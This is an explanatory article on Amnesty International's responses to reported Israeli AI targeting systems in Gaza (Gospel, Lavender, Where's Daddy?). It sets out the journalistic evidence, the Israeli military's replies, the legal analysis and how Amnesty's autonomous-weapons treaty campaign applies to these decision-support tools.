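# Amnesty International's statements on AI targeting systems in Israel's Gaza military operations

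## The targeting systems and what has been reported about them

Amnesty International is a human rights organisation, founded in London in 1961, that investigates abuses and campaigns to end them. Its statements on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza respond to journalists' reports. They matter because Amnesty both investigates individual Israeli air strikes and campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

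On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza much faster than in its earlier wars there. By its own count, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, compared with roughly 5,300 to 6,200 in the whole 51-day war of 2014. On 30 November 2023 +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* attributed this pace partly to Gospel, a system that produced targets faster than people could. +972, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, worked on the story with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. On 3 April 2024 the two outlets published a second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which revealed two more systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy?. Amnesty commented on this investigation the same month. The first investigation draws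 on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and the second on six intelligence officers who served in the war. All spoke anonymously.

### How the systems reportedly work

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other structures. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it processes more surveillance data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Each target file includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike on the house would kill. A person looks over the target before the attack, but one former officer said they need not spend long on it. Another source, who worked in the unit the army set up in 2019 to speed up targeting, compared the work to a factory in which superiors judged staff by the number of targets they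 produced.

Lavender rates people, and +972 Magazine describes how it works in more detail. The army collects surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers give the software the records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learns which features those records share. It then looks for those features in everyone else and rates almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone rated above it becomes a potential target. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, says features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise a person's rating in this kind of "target machine". The book does not mention Lavender by name.

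Computer scientists call this technique positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain confirmed examples of what the software should find but none of what it should rule out, so a rating measures how closely a person resembles known suspects, not what the person has done. The ratings therefore depend on who is labelled a suspect. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which would make civilians with similar communication patterns more likely to score highly. Other sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

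Once Lavender has marked someone, Where's Daddy? tracks his location and alerts an officer when he enters his family's house, which the officer can then mark for bombing. According to the sources, the army often preferred to strike suspects at home because the surveillance system could easily link each resident to a house. Officers then compared the expected civilian deaths with the permitted number and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one if the suspect was junior. Sometimes the army bombed a house with the family inside after the suspect had left, because nobody had confirmed in real time that he was still there. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* supports part of this account, reporting that the military sometimes struck several hours after last locating a target and often estimated civilian presence from phone use across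 a wider neighbourhood.

### The reported figures

The best-known number about Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that "this machine" had generated 100 new targets a day, where the army had at times created 50 a year in Gaza. Those figures don't measure the quality of the targets. Kochavi was describing the fighting of May 2021, not the war that began in 2023, and in the passage that +972 Magazine quotes, he credits the AI of the new targeting unit without naming Gospel. The IDF has since confirmed that it first used Gospel operationally in 2021.

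The figure of 37,000 comes from four of the six officers in the Lavender investigation and counts people the software marked as potential targets, not people Israel attacked or killed. One of the officers, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said the system reached this total "at its peak" and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. For comparison, Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at roughly 30,000, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

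The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a single internal test. The sources said that around two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held across 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked, but there are two reasons to doubt this estimate. First, +972 Magazine describes the test in one place as a check of affiliation with Hamas and in another as a check of membership of its military wing. The legal difference is large because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. Second, B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which would let in weaker matches and probably make the error rate higher than in the test.

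B. estimated that he spent "20 seconds" on each target. In that time he checked that the person was male, which he could usually tell from a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Other sources agreed that this was the only check on the identity of junior suspects before the army bombed their homes, so his description of the check has wider support than his estimate of how long it took. Expected civilian deaths were still considered separately after this check.

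One source said that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The limits were far higher for senior commanders. One source said that the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. The accounts do not fully agree on timing. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, but other sources said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war and that the largest expansion of the tracking lists came some weeks later.

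### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF (2024) published its fullest answer, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that combines datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine more closely. Lavender, it says, is a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says that an analyst must examine the sources independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors. It told the Washington Post, in a statement the NZ Herald also carried, that if anything they had "minimised collateral damage".

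In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied that Lavender is a list of people approved for attack and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that commanders assess proportionality separately for each strike, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians.

Neither statement mentions Where's Daddy?, the length of the analyst's check, the accuracy test or the number of people whom Lavender rates or marks. The IDF also does not seem to contest the scale of target production. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that compares the two accounts, points out that the military itself advertised large-scale target production. It also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend the tools as only a preliminary step before more careful work.

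Part of the disagreement may arise because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did on shift. The IDF could have required an independent examination, and an officer could still have spent only 20 seconds on it. But the officers also said that the army authorised them to adopt Lavender's results without looking at the underlying intelligence, which the IDF says its rules forbid. These two claims contrad​ict each other, and internal orders from October 2023 would probably show which is correct.

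### What has support beyond the anonymous officers

Human Rights Watch (2024) made the most thorough outside assessment in September of that year, using official statements, interviews, media reports and material published by the Israeli military. It cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool rates people by their resemblance to known militants, and Human Rights Watch believes that it is either Lavender or built on the same technology. In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation, even if the tool described there was not Lavender.

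Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, though it could not confirm further technical details. In May 2024, it found operational data that the military had apparently left by mistake in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each a population figure that matched a ten-year-old census. The data seem to belong to a fourth system, which tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people remain in an area. If planners relied on such figures, they could have concluded that a crowded block was nearly empty.

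Public Israeli statements establish that Gospel and Lavender exist, that Gospel suggests targets and that the army can produce targets far faster than before. The presentation shows that Unit 8200 had a tool for rating people. The anonymous officers are the only source for the figures of 37,000, 10 per cent and 20 seconds, and for the allowance of 15 or 20 civilians. Their testimony deserves some weight because they had used the systems and not all of them were critics. B. said that the statistical approach had "proven itself", and another officer defended accepting errors when the suspect was junior. But Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims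 without access to the systems.

In the release accompanying its assessment, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the IDF had not answered a letter of detailed questions sent on 13 May. Human Rights Watch also called for impartial investigations.

### The legal terms

The rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to attacks whatever technology an army uses. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, traces this rule to Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and treats it as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.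 Precaution requires an attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimize civilian harm, including verifying the target.

Under the laws of war, an army must presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender replaces this presumption with suspicion based on criteria that an algorithm developed and no one can inspect. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths would omit the case-by-case weighing that proportionality requires, because the military value of killing a junior suspect varies. On precaution, Human Rights Watch considers phone location too unreliable to show that a particular person is in a particular house, especially in a war in which people lose, lend and exchange their phones. It does not claim that a strike on a commander at home is always unlawful. It concludes that if the army acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny and civilians suffered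 as a result, the army broke the laws of war, and the attacks could amount to war crimes.

Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. None of the three systems is an autonomous weapons system, which detects a target through its sensors and applies force to it without an immediate human command. Human Rights Watch makes this distinction, as does the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*. Both add that the human role can shrink until it involves little judgment. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even against contrary evidence. There is a separate dispute over whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should cover systems like Lavender.

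### The record in 2026

The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak take a firmer legal position than Human Rights Watch did, holding that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. They published a paper on the system in June 2026 and explained it that September in an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). In the interview, they base their argument on Lavender's design, in which a threshold applied to a statistical likeness turns people into targets before anyone has established what they do. They place Lavender at an early stage of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its results pass into coordination and timing systems and end up in the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops. Woodcock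 and Rehak cite the +972 investigation for the data that feed Lavender, so their work adds more to the legal case than to the factual one.

More testimony came out the same month in *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, and Rachel Szor. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years and concealed their identities. They had already published some of the testimony, so the 24 may include officers from the 2023 and 2024 reporting. The IDF rejected the film's account of its targeting as "distorted, misleading and disingenuous" in a document quoted in Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026).

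*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, focuses on the scale of killing that the systems allowed rather than on their reliability. It begins with an exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. A month later it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues that Israel's leaders already had the intent and that AI supplied the means.

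The sequence fits The New York Times's report that the military used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and then turned to an unproven AI-based method. But the sequence does not show how much of the increase came from software. The army had also decided that it could kill any member of Hamas's military wing at home, a policy it had previously applied only to senior commanders, and that decision alone would have added thousands of names. Without automation, though, the army would have struggled to locate so many people so quickly, which is Ben Daniel's main argument. He also answers the IDF's main defence, that a commander assesses every strike individually. Even if that is true, he argues, the law judges attacks one at a time, so an army that produces thousands of targets can comply with the law in each attack and still kill on an enormous scale.

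## Amnesty's April 2024 response and its calls for investigation

Amnesty's first public response to the Lavender investigation seems to have been a short comment to Al Jazeera in early April 2024 from Alia Al Ghussain, who researches AI and human rights at Amnesty. The wording survives in a forum repost of Al Jazeera's item, *Amnesty ‘alarmed’ by Israel reportedly using AI-powered systems in Gaza*. Al Ghussain said Amnesty had "grave concerns" that such systems would contribute to the dehumanisation and "relentless killings" of Palestinians in Gaza and to the destruction of civilian infrastructure. She also warned that they could worsen existing restrictions on movement and aid deliveries.

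Al Ghussain supported her concern with Amnesty's earlier research on facial recognition and with an order from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that rules on disputes between states. She gave no evidence from Amnesty about Lavender and did not call for an inquiry into it.

Amnesty does not seem to have demanded an inquiry into Lavender elsewhere that month. The Israel page of Amnesty International's UK website lists no statement about the system between 3 and 22 April. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director, called for "transparent independent investigations" in *Gaza*, an Amnesty press release of 24 April, but she was referring to mass graves near two hospitals. Amnesty also seems to have issued no statement on Gospel when +972 first reported on it in November 2023.

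### The research on facial recognition

The comment draws on Amnesty International's surveillance research in *Automated Apartheid*, published in May 2023. Amnesty had concluded in 2022 that Israel's treatment of Palestinians amounts to apartheid, a system in which one racial group dominates and systematically oppresses another. *Automated Apartheid* examines how facial recognition helps Israel maintain that system in Hebron and East Jerusalem.

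The main discovery was Red Wolf, a facial recognition system that witnesses first encountered at Hebron checkpoints in 2022. According to Amnesty, Palestinians are the only residents of the Israeli-controlled part of the city who have to use these checkpoints, and the system's databases hold only Palestinians' data. Red Wolf scans people's faces as they pass and records them even if they never agreed to register. Eyad, a Hebron resident, told Amnesty that soldiers can stop a person from reaching his own house because his name is not in the database. Soldiers also use a phone app, Blue Wolf, to photograph and register Palestinians, and the app ranks military units by how many pictures they take.

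Amnesty interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans, supplied testimony from soldiers, including a commander and two officers who had served in early 2022. Amnesty's researchers also mapped cameras across ten square kilometres of East Jerusalem and authenticated 39 videos, 15 of which showed detentions in which soldiers or police appeared to use surveillance technology. They could not map cameras in Hebron because of the risk to staff. One researcher told +972 that they also could not examine Red Wolf's software (Kawash, 2023, *The system learns to recognize you*). The account of how Red Wolf works therefore depends on people who used it or passed through it, much as the account of Lavender depends on intelligence officers.

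The Israeli government did not answer the letter that Amnesty sent two weeks before publication. The army said afterwards that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Amnesty accepts that some of Israel's restrictions may have had legitimate security aims but considers the way Israel applied them disproportionate and discriminatory.

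This research gives Al Ghussain's concern some support. Amnesty found that the Israeli military had built databases containing only Palestinians and that soldiers acted on what their screens showed. An activist in Hebron said that soldiers' behaviour changed as soon as they had scanned someone's face and could see the person's information. The military already relies on data about Hebron's residents when deciding who may walk home, which makes it more plausible that it would rely on data about Gaza's residents when choosing targets.

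But the research is not evidence about Lavender. Red Wolf matches a face to a stored record, while Lavender reportedly estimates whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the two can fail in different ways. Amnesty also excluded Gaza from the study, partly because of where its researchers could get meaningful access. Al Ghussain's warning about freedom of movement probably comes from this earlier work, since it fits checkpoints better than air strikes.

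### The court's January 2024 order

Al Ghussain said people should view the systems in the context of an International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruling that Israel's actions in Gaza could plausibly amount to genocide. This overstates what the court decided. South Africa had brought a case in December 2023 accusing Israel of breaching the Genocide Convention, and asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the rights at stake while a case continues. The court granted several of them in its *Order of 26 January 2024* (2024). *ICJ Orders Israel to Take All Measures to Prevent Genocide in Gaza* (Russell, 2024) reports that the court's president, Joan Donoghue, read out that the facts and circumstances were sufficient to conclude that some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible.

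Donoghue, who had since retired, explained the difference in a BBC interview on 25 April 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Former ICJ President clarifies court's ruling on South Africa's case against Israel* (2024) quotes her as saying that the court "did not decide that the claim of genocide was plausible". The court decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim. It also emphasised that this right was at risk of irreparable harm, according to the BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel*.

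Judge Dalveer Bhandari, however, treated Israel's conduct as relevant to whether the rights were plausible, while noting that the court was not deciding the merits. His declaration is listed in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024). Al Ghussain also spoke roughly three weeks before Donoghue's interview, and Donoghue said the media often made this error. Amnesty's later wording is more accurate. It writes in *Pull the Plug* (2025), a briefing about companies, that the court found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to Palestinians' rights under the Convention.

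### The UN experts' statement

On 15 April 2024 five independent UN experts commented on the same reports (UN News, *News in Brief 15 April 2024*, 2024). All five were special rapporteurs, who report to the Human Rights Council but serve in a personal capacity and are not UN staff. They included Francesca Albanese, whose mandate covers the Palestinian territory occupied since 1967. In a statement that the UN published in full, they named Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. They said that "if proven true", the use of these systems, together with less human effort to avoid civilian harm, would help to explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes in Gaza. Amnesty named all three systems only in a later joint statement with other organisations.

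The experts therefore made a causal claim that Al Ghussain did not. They supported it by noting that more than 15,000 people had died in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to be relying heavily on AI to choose targets. The timing is suggestive, but the army had also loosened its rules on civilian deaths in those weeks, and the experts did not separate the two causes. They called the 15,000 almost half of all civilian deaths so far. They put total deaths at just over 33,000, and Gaza's Health Ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, so they seem to have counted everyone killed as a civilian.

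The statement is also harsher than Amnesty's comment about the war as a whole. The experts described the destruction of housing as a crime against humanity and referred to "acts of genocide", a charge Amnesty made eight months later. They wanted Israel and the countries that had supported the war to take part in a reparative approach to rebuilding Gaza. Like Al Ghussain, they did not ask for an investigation of the targeting systems.

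### How Amnesty investigates air strikes

Amnesty's own evidence about the bombing comes from the sites of Israeli strikes. *You Feel Like You Are Subhuman*, the genocide report Amnesty International published in December 2024, reviews 15 air strikes between 7 October 2023 and 20 April 2024. The strikes killed at least 334 civilians, including at least 141 children. Twelve of the strikes hit homes or other residential buildings, and the other three hit a church, a street and a public market.

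Fieldworkers visited all 15 sites, where they photographed weapon fragments and looked for signs of a military target nearby. Researchers outside Gaza then interviewed 74 people by phone or online, 66 of them survivors or other witnesses and eight relatives of the dead. They compared satellite images of each site and used the photographs to identify weapons. They also compiled a list of victims from families, hospitals and the Health Ministry. To find out whether any of the dead were fighters, they questioned local residents and searched armed groups' social media accounts for tributes, since these groups often publicly mourn their members.

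Amnesty sent its findings to Israel's Defence Ministry in five letters, and in October 2024 it asked again about all 15 strikes. It received no reply. The army commented to the media on the strikes on the church and on the street in al-Maghazi refugee camp, but Amnesty considered these explanations vague and unsupported. It concluded that each of the 15 strikes was either a direct attack on civilians or an indiscriminate attack, and was likely to be a war crime.

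Amnesty's investigation of the strike on the Shehada family's house in Rafah is typical of this work. Abdallah Shehada, a 69-year-old retired surgeon, owned the three-storey building. About 45 people were living there, including some 20 members of the Nasman family, relatives who had fled Gaza City. At about 11.45 on the morning of 14 December 2023, an Israeli strike destroyed the house and killed 31 people, 11 of them children. Amnesty first counted 30 dead, then learned that a passer-by had also died. Satellite images show the house standing on 6 December and destroyed by 24 December. Ahmad Nasman, a physiotherapist who lost his wife, three children, parents and sister, said it took him four days to recover his baby daughter's body. Amnesty found no evidence of a military objective.

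That last finding is the most important legally but also the hardest to establish from outside. Amnesty can show that nobody it interviewed knew of a fighter in the house and that no armed group claimed any of the dead as a member. It cannot rule out that the army was looking for someone the neighbours did not know about or who had already left. The army could answer this by saying what it was aiming at, but in nearly all these cases it has not. Even if there was a real target, the strike could still have been disproportionate.

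The 15 strikes are also not a random sample. Amnesty did preliminary fieldwork on 124 others and established that Israel had carried them out, but it could not firmly conclude whether they were lawful, partly because Israel kept Amnesty's staff out of Gaza and fieldworkers lost contact with survivors. The 15 cases therefore show that likely unlawful strikes happened repeatedly, but not what share of all strikes were unlawful.

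### Why the rubble does not show whether AI chose the target

The strike on the Shehada house could have come about in several ways. Lavender could have wrongly marked someone who lived there, or Where's Daddy? could have sent an alert about a man who had since left. Gospel could have recommended the building as a target. An analyst could have made a mistake without any of these tools, or a commander could have deliberately attacked civilians. The rubble and the list of victims would be the same in each case, so only Israeli records, such as the target file, the system's logs and the approval given before the strike, could show which happened.

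Amnesty does not need these records to argue that an attack was unlawful, because the same law applies whether the address came from a person or a program. The records matter more for deciding who is responsible and whether that person meant to kill civilians or relied on a bad recommendation.

The timing of the strikes is another reason not to count all 15 as evidence about Lavender. Five of them, which killed 129 people, took place between 7 and 10 October 2023, before the army reportedly approved wide reliance on Lavender. Gospel was already in use by then, so AI could still have been involved, but no published evidence links it to any of the 15 strikes.

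### The call to the International Criminal Court

Amnesty's clearest call for a criminal investigation in the months after the Lavender story concerned three Israeli strikes in April 2024. On 27 May 2024, Amnesty International (2024) asked the International Criminal Court (ICC) to investigate them as war crimes. A strike on a street in al-Maghazi on 16 April killed 15 people, some of them children playing table football. Strikes on two family homes in Rafah on 19 and 20 April killed nine and 20 people respectively. In total, the three strikes killed 44 people, including 32 children.

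For this investigation, Amnesty International interviewed 17 survivors and witnesses and examined the remains of the munitions. It again found no military target. *Amnesty seeks war crimes probe into three Israel strikes* reports that Amnesty requested the war crimes probe a week after the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, applied for arrest warrants against Netanyahu and Hamas leaders. Amnesty presented the strikes as part of a broader pattern of war crimes and did not attribute them to AI.

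### The genocide report

Amnesty's December 2024 report covers the first nine months of the war. Its chapters on killings and on the pattern of Israeli attacks do not name Gospel, Lavender or Where's Daddy?, and neither its table of contents nor its glossary has an entry on AI. Amnesty knew +972's work, because the report cites the magazine's interviews with soldiers who described permission to shoot anyone in a "no-go zone". Amnesty does not explain why it left out the targeting systems, but it may have done so because it had not itself confirmed the reporting on them.

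Amnesty International cites Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government, on the Israeli army's tolerance of civilian deaths. Lewis compared the number of deaths with the number of strikes and the number of fighters that Israel said it had killed. He concluded that Israel apparently accepted far more civilian deaths than the US military does. His analysis does not depend on the anonymous officers who spoke to +972. It agrees with their accounts but cannot confirm the specific limits they described.

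Unlawful killing is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Amnesty infers this intent from the attacks, the repeated mass displacement, the obstruction of aid and statements by Israeli officials. It reviewed 102 statements that dehumanised Palestinians or called for or justified crimes against them. Of these, 22 came from senior figures, including members of the war and security cabinets, and appeared to call for or justify genocidal acts. Amnesty acknowledges that many other Israeli statements included promises to respect the law, but it considers the 102 more consistent with what the army did.

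International courts infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Israel says it was fighting Hamas, which operated among civilians. Amnesty replies that a state can have a military goal and a genocidal one at the same time, and that destroying Palestinians to destroy Hamas would still be genocide. A court that saw the war against Hamas as a reasonable explanation for the whole pattern would not find genocide, even if it agreed with Amnesty about all 15 strikes.

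Amnesty says that the strikes cannot reasonably have been mistakes, because one of the world's most technologically advanced armies repeated them so many times. The reports about Lavender complicate this argument, because a flawed system whose results officers barely check would repeatedly produce the same kind of mistake. *Human in the Loop or Human in the Dark* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues more generally that targeting systems like Lavender have made genocidal intent harder to prove.

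Amnesty considered recklessness as an alternative explanation and rejected it, though without discussing AI. It argues that attacks that continue for months despite court orders and warnings from allies are hard to explain as recklessness. The same argument would apply to an army that kept using a faulty system after seeing the results. Much of Amnesty's case concerns officials' decisions rather than targeting software, such as how much food and fuel entered Gaza and where to send displaced people. If AI errors explained some of the strikes, they would weaken what Amnesty infers from the bombing but not what it infers from the siege.

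Israel called the report "entirely false" and "based on lies", according to *Amnesty accuses Israel of 'genocide' in Gaza*. Amnesty's Israeli branch said it had not been involved in the research and "does not accept" the accusation of genocide.

The report's demands for accountability are much broader than an inquiry into AI. Amnesty International calls on Israel to stop the prohibited acts, to suspend and investigate officials suspected of genocide, to prosecute them where there is enough evidence, and to cooperate with the ICJ. It also makes recommendations to other states and the ICC prosecutor. Amnesty assessed only the Israeli state's responsibility, so it wants impartial investigations to determine which individuals, including commanders, are criminally responsible. In May 2024, Israel's chief military lawyer said military police had opened criminal investigations into 70 incidents.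 As far as Amnesty knew at the end of September, none concerned the 15 strikes.

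## How Amnesty's autonomous weapons campaign applies to Lavender and Gospel

Amnesty was campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons long before journalists reported on Gospel and Lavender. It is a founder member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 that had more than 300 member organisations by June 2026. Amnesty took a particular interest in policing. In 2018 its AI researcher Rasha Abdul Rahim complained that the debate had largely overlooked police use of such weapons. She noted that Israel had recently used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*.

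### The treaty Amnesty wants

Amnesty set out its demands in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The submission defines autonomous weapons as those that detect and attack targets using sensor inputs, without "an immediate human command". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several existing examples, including the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives at the radar signals it detects.

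The treaty would ban systems that inherently cannot operate under meaningful human control. It would also ban systems that target people, whether a person's presence triggers them or they use human characteristics to select targets. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal but regulated, and states would have a positive duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The Harpy would probably be regulated rather than banned, since it attacks radars.

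### The April 2024 submission

Amnesty sent the submission on 24 April 2024, three weeks after the Lavender investigation came out. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, and Amnesty wrote about policing because much of the debate had focused on war. The submission did not name Lavender or Gospel. Amnesty had worked on police use of autonomous weapons for years, so it may have kept to the subject it had planned.

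Amnesty warned that many police forces keep large databases that connect biometric data, such as face scans, to other personal records, and that it would be "a short step" to feed these into a weapon that targets suspects. The only link to Israel is a footnote citing *Automated Apartheid*, Amnesty's 2023 report on facial recognition, for an example of such databases. Israel had reportedly already taken a similar step with Lavender, which used patterns of communication instead of faces, although people still ordered the attacks.

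Amnesty's main argument is that the use of force requires human judgement. Police officers must try to persuade and calm people before using force, and must keep reassessing whether force is still necessary. A weapon with fixed instructions cannot do this. A weapon that adapted to subtle changes in behaviour might come closer, but it would also become unpredictable, so Amnesty argues that nobody could meaningfully control it.

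Only part of this applies in war, where soldiers may kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, without first trying to arrest him. Unpredictability is still a problem. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who cannot anticipate how a system will behave cannot comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Attackers must also judge a person's present condition, because the law protects a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A rating based on his past communications would not show either.

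Amnesty points out that the law binds states and individuals, not machines. Senior police officers are responsible for unlawful force that they knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent. Amnesty fears that autonomous weapons would blur this responsibility by distancing people from the decision and making the weapon's effects harder to foresee. Military commanders have a similar responsibility for war crimes by their subordinates, so the argument applies in war too. But it fits Lavender less well than a fully autonomous weapon, because an officer reportedly approved each target and the army reportedly knew from its own test that some would be wrong. This means there are people to hold responsible if investigators can get the records.

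Amnesty also argues that using autonomous weapons against people violates their dignity, which it treats as the basis of the right to life. Human Rights Watch (2024) made the same point in its own submission to the Secretary-General, quoting Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, who said that the targets become "zeros and ones". This objection would apply even if Lavender marked only real militants, which makes it morally far-reaching but hard to turn into a rule of war. The law allows artillery crews, for example, to kill people they never see if the target is lawful.

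Of Amnesty's concerns, bias is the easiest to apply to these systems. Amnesty gives the example of facial recognition, which can lead to profiling by ethnicity or gender. Almost everyone Lavender covered was Palestinian, so the likelier problem was bias against particular groups of Palestinians, such as civil defence workers, whom its training data reportedly included.

### Testing a Lavender strike against the definition

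A civil defence worker in Gaza City might use his phone in ways that resemble how known militants use theirs. Lavender would give him a high rating, and he would become a potential target because that rating is above the threshold officers have set. The phone data could be called sensor inputs, so this stage arguably meets the detection part of Amnesty's definition, but Lavender would not have applied any force.

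An analyst then listens to a recording of the man's voice, confirms that he is male and approves him as a target, perhaps in 20 seconds. When the man's phone enters his family's house that evening, Where's Daddy? sends an alert to an officer's screen. This is the closest the process comes to a sensor setting off an attack, but the officer still has to mark the house for bombing. Someone compares the expected civilian deaths with the permitted number, and a pilot drops an unguided bomb, which has no sensors to look for a target.

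The strike therefore falls outside the definition, because a person ordered it after the software had found the target. The same is true of a strike on a building that Gospel recommends. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The officer in this example, by contrast, knows the man's name and address and chooses when to attack, even if he is wrong about who the man is.

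Either of two changes would bring the strike within the definition. The army could connect Where's Daddy? to an armed drone that attacked as soon as the phone entered the house. An officer might have approved the man's name days earlier, but that would hardly be an immediate command, because the phone signal would determine when and where the drone fired. The army could also treat every target as approved unless an analyst objected in time. If the analyst did nothing, the attack would go ahead without any command.

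The reported practice is harder to classify. An analyst who approves whatever the software recommends still gives a command in the literal sense, but the command adds nothing to the decision. The officers' accounts come close to this. Their check could stop a strike if the voice was a woman's, but they had permission to accept Lavender's output on whether the man belonged to an armed group, so their approval was a formality on that question.

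Amnesty's definition of autonomous weapons depends on whether a person gives the command, while its standard of meaningful human control depends on how well that person understands and considers it. The reported 20-second check could therefore count as a command under the definition and still fail the standard. Amnesty also proposes a duty to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force". Because this duty would be part of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it is more natural to read it as limited to those weapons, though a broad reading could include Lavender. If negotiators included Lavender in the treaty, Amnesty's proposed ban on targeting people would probably apply, because Lavender selects people by their characteristics. Gospel's status would be less clear because it recommends buildings.

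### How campaigners widened their demands

Stop Killer Robots likewise accepted that neither Lavender nor Gospel is an autonomous weapon, but it argued that Lavender shows two of the main problems with such weapons. One is digital dehumanisation, the coalition's term for reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. The other is the loss of meaningful human control.

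The coalition then presented the case as evidence that states urgently need a treaty on autonomous weapons. The case only partly supports that conclusion. Lavender shows how little human control can remain in a modern army, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would still allow the Israeli army to use Lavender.

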